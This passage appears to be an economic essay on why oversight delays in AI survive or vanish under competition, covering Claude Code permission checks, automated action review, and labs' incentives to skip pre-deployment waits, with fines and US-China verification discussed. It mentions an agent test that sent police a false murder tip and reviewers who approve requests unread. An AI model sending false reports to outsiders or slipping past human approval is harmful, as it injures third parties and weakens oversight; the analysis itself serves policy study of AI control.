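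Delays on small actions have been less likely to survive. Developers often switch off Claude Code's permission checks, even though their own files are at risk. One reason may be that the checks rarely catch anything harmful. A bookmaker sees goals in most football matches and quickly learns why bets are delayed, but a developer can approve hundreds of harmless commands before meeting a bad one, so the checks are a constant annoyance and their benefit is hard to see.

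Sellers have responded much as Smarkets did. Anthropic now has software check most of Claude Code's actions and asks the user less often. This may have made users safer, because human reviewers missed many dangerous commands in the company's test. Competition will probably keep removing routine approvals but leave a few for payments, deletions and messages to strangers.

The case is different when an agent harms an outsider. The Philadelphia police gained nothing from the speed of the test that sent them a false tip about a murder, and they had no way to ask for a delay. A customer who wants fast work has little reason to accept a delay that protects other people. A law that made companies compensate outsiders for harm their agents cause would give those companies a reason to add delays, as the refund rule did for British banks.

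Buyers also can't easily judge the quality of the oversight. They can see whether an agent stops and asks, but it is much harder to see whether anyone reads the queued requests or how often the seller's automatic checker misses something. A seller could advertise human oversight while its reviewers approve requests without reading them.

### Companies racing to build better models

AI developers' situation is closer to the two-firm game. A company that waits before using its new model slows its own research, while everyone shares much of the benefit, which is a lower chance of a dangerous model. Outsiders can't see which model the company's researchers are using, so they can't tell whether it has skipped the wait.

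Competition could remove deliberate delays because the race is close. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a new model raises researchers' speed from two to three times normal, waiting 14 days to use it delays the next model by about five days, which a company can probably accept even if its competitors don't wait. Waiting 60 days would delay each model by 20 days, or 100 days over five models, which could be the company's whole lead. Customers and investors might leave a company that fell behind because of a precaution they couldn't see.

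Amodei accepts that competition pushes companies to cut corners, and calls this race to the bottom "very real". He argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

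In the game, talented staff who prefer a careful employer are a reward for waiting, the b in b + f > 1. Budish and colleagues found that an exchange may never adopt a reform because it loses its profit when rivals copy the reform. But Anthropic says that it wants rivals to copy its safety practices, so the prospect of being copied shouldn't deter it.

The evidence for a race to the top comes from the head of Anthropic, a company that benefits from being thought careful. His best recent example is letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, has advocated similar steps for the whole industry. That is consistent with a race to the top, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's example caused it. Evaluators also slow research much less than a long delay does, so rivals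 may copy practices like this one without adopting long delays.

Amodei also thinks that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A long wait would weaken the position that makes Anthropic's example worth following.

Some companies may wait because they fear their own models. If a company expects to lose more than 1 point from accidents by skipping the delay, it will wait even without a penalty. But companies disagree about the danger, and the one that worries least will skip the delay first. The others, which would otherwise have kept waiting, then have to choose between falling behind and taking a risk they think is unwise.

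Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes would deal with this competitive pressure inside the United States by binding every company at the frontier. Suppose that skipping a 60-day wait is worth $500 million to a company and that auditors would catch one skip in four. The fine would have to be more than $2 billion to deter skipping. If evaluators on site caught three in four, about $670 million would be enough. Better inspection may be easier to get, since legislators tend to resist very large fines.

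A US law would not bind a developer in China, which could leave American companies in the position of the firm that gets 0 while its rival gets 4. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must be kept from building AI first. How much this matters for a shorter wait depends on the size of the American lead. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If that is about right and Chinese companies didn't wait, American companies with a one-year lead could wait and still arrive first, but they would lose a three-month lead.

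Amodei proposes that democratic governments set the pace together with industry, seek a safety agreement with China, and keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. A rival short of chips gains less ground during a delay, so companies have less to lose by waiting. But the controls may also make China less willing to sign an agreement, and without one Chinese companies have no reason to wait except their own caution.

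An agreement would need a way to check compliance. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither government could use it to find out which model the other country's researchers are using.
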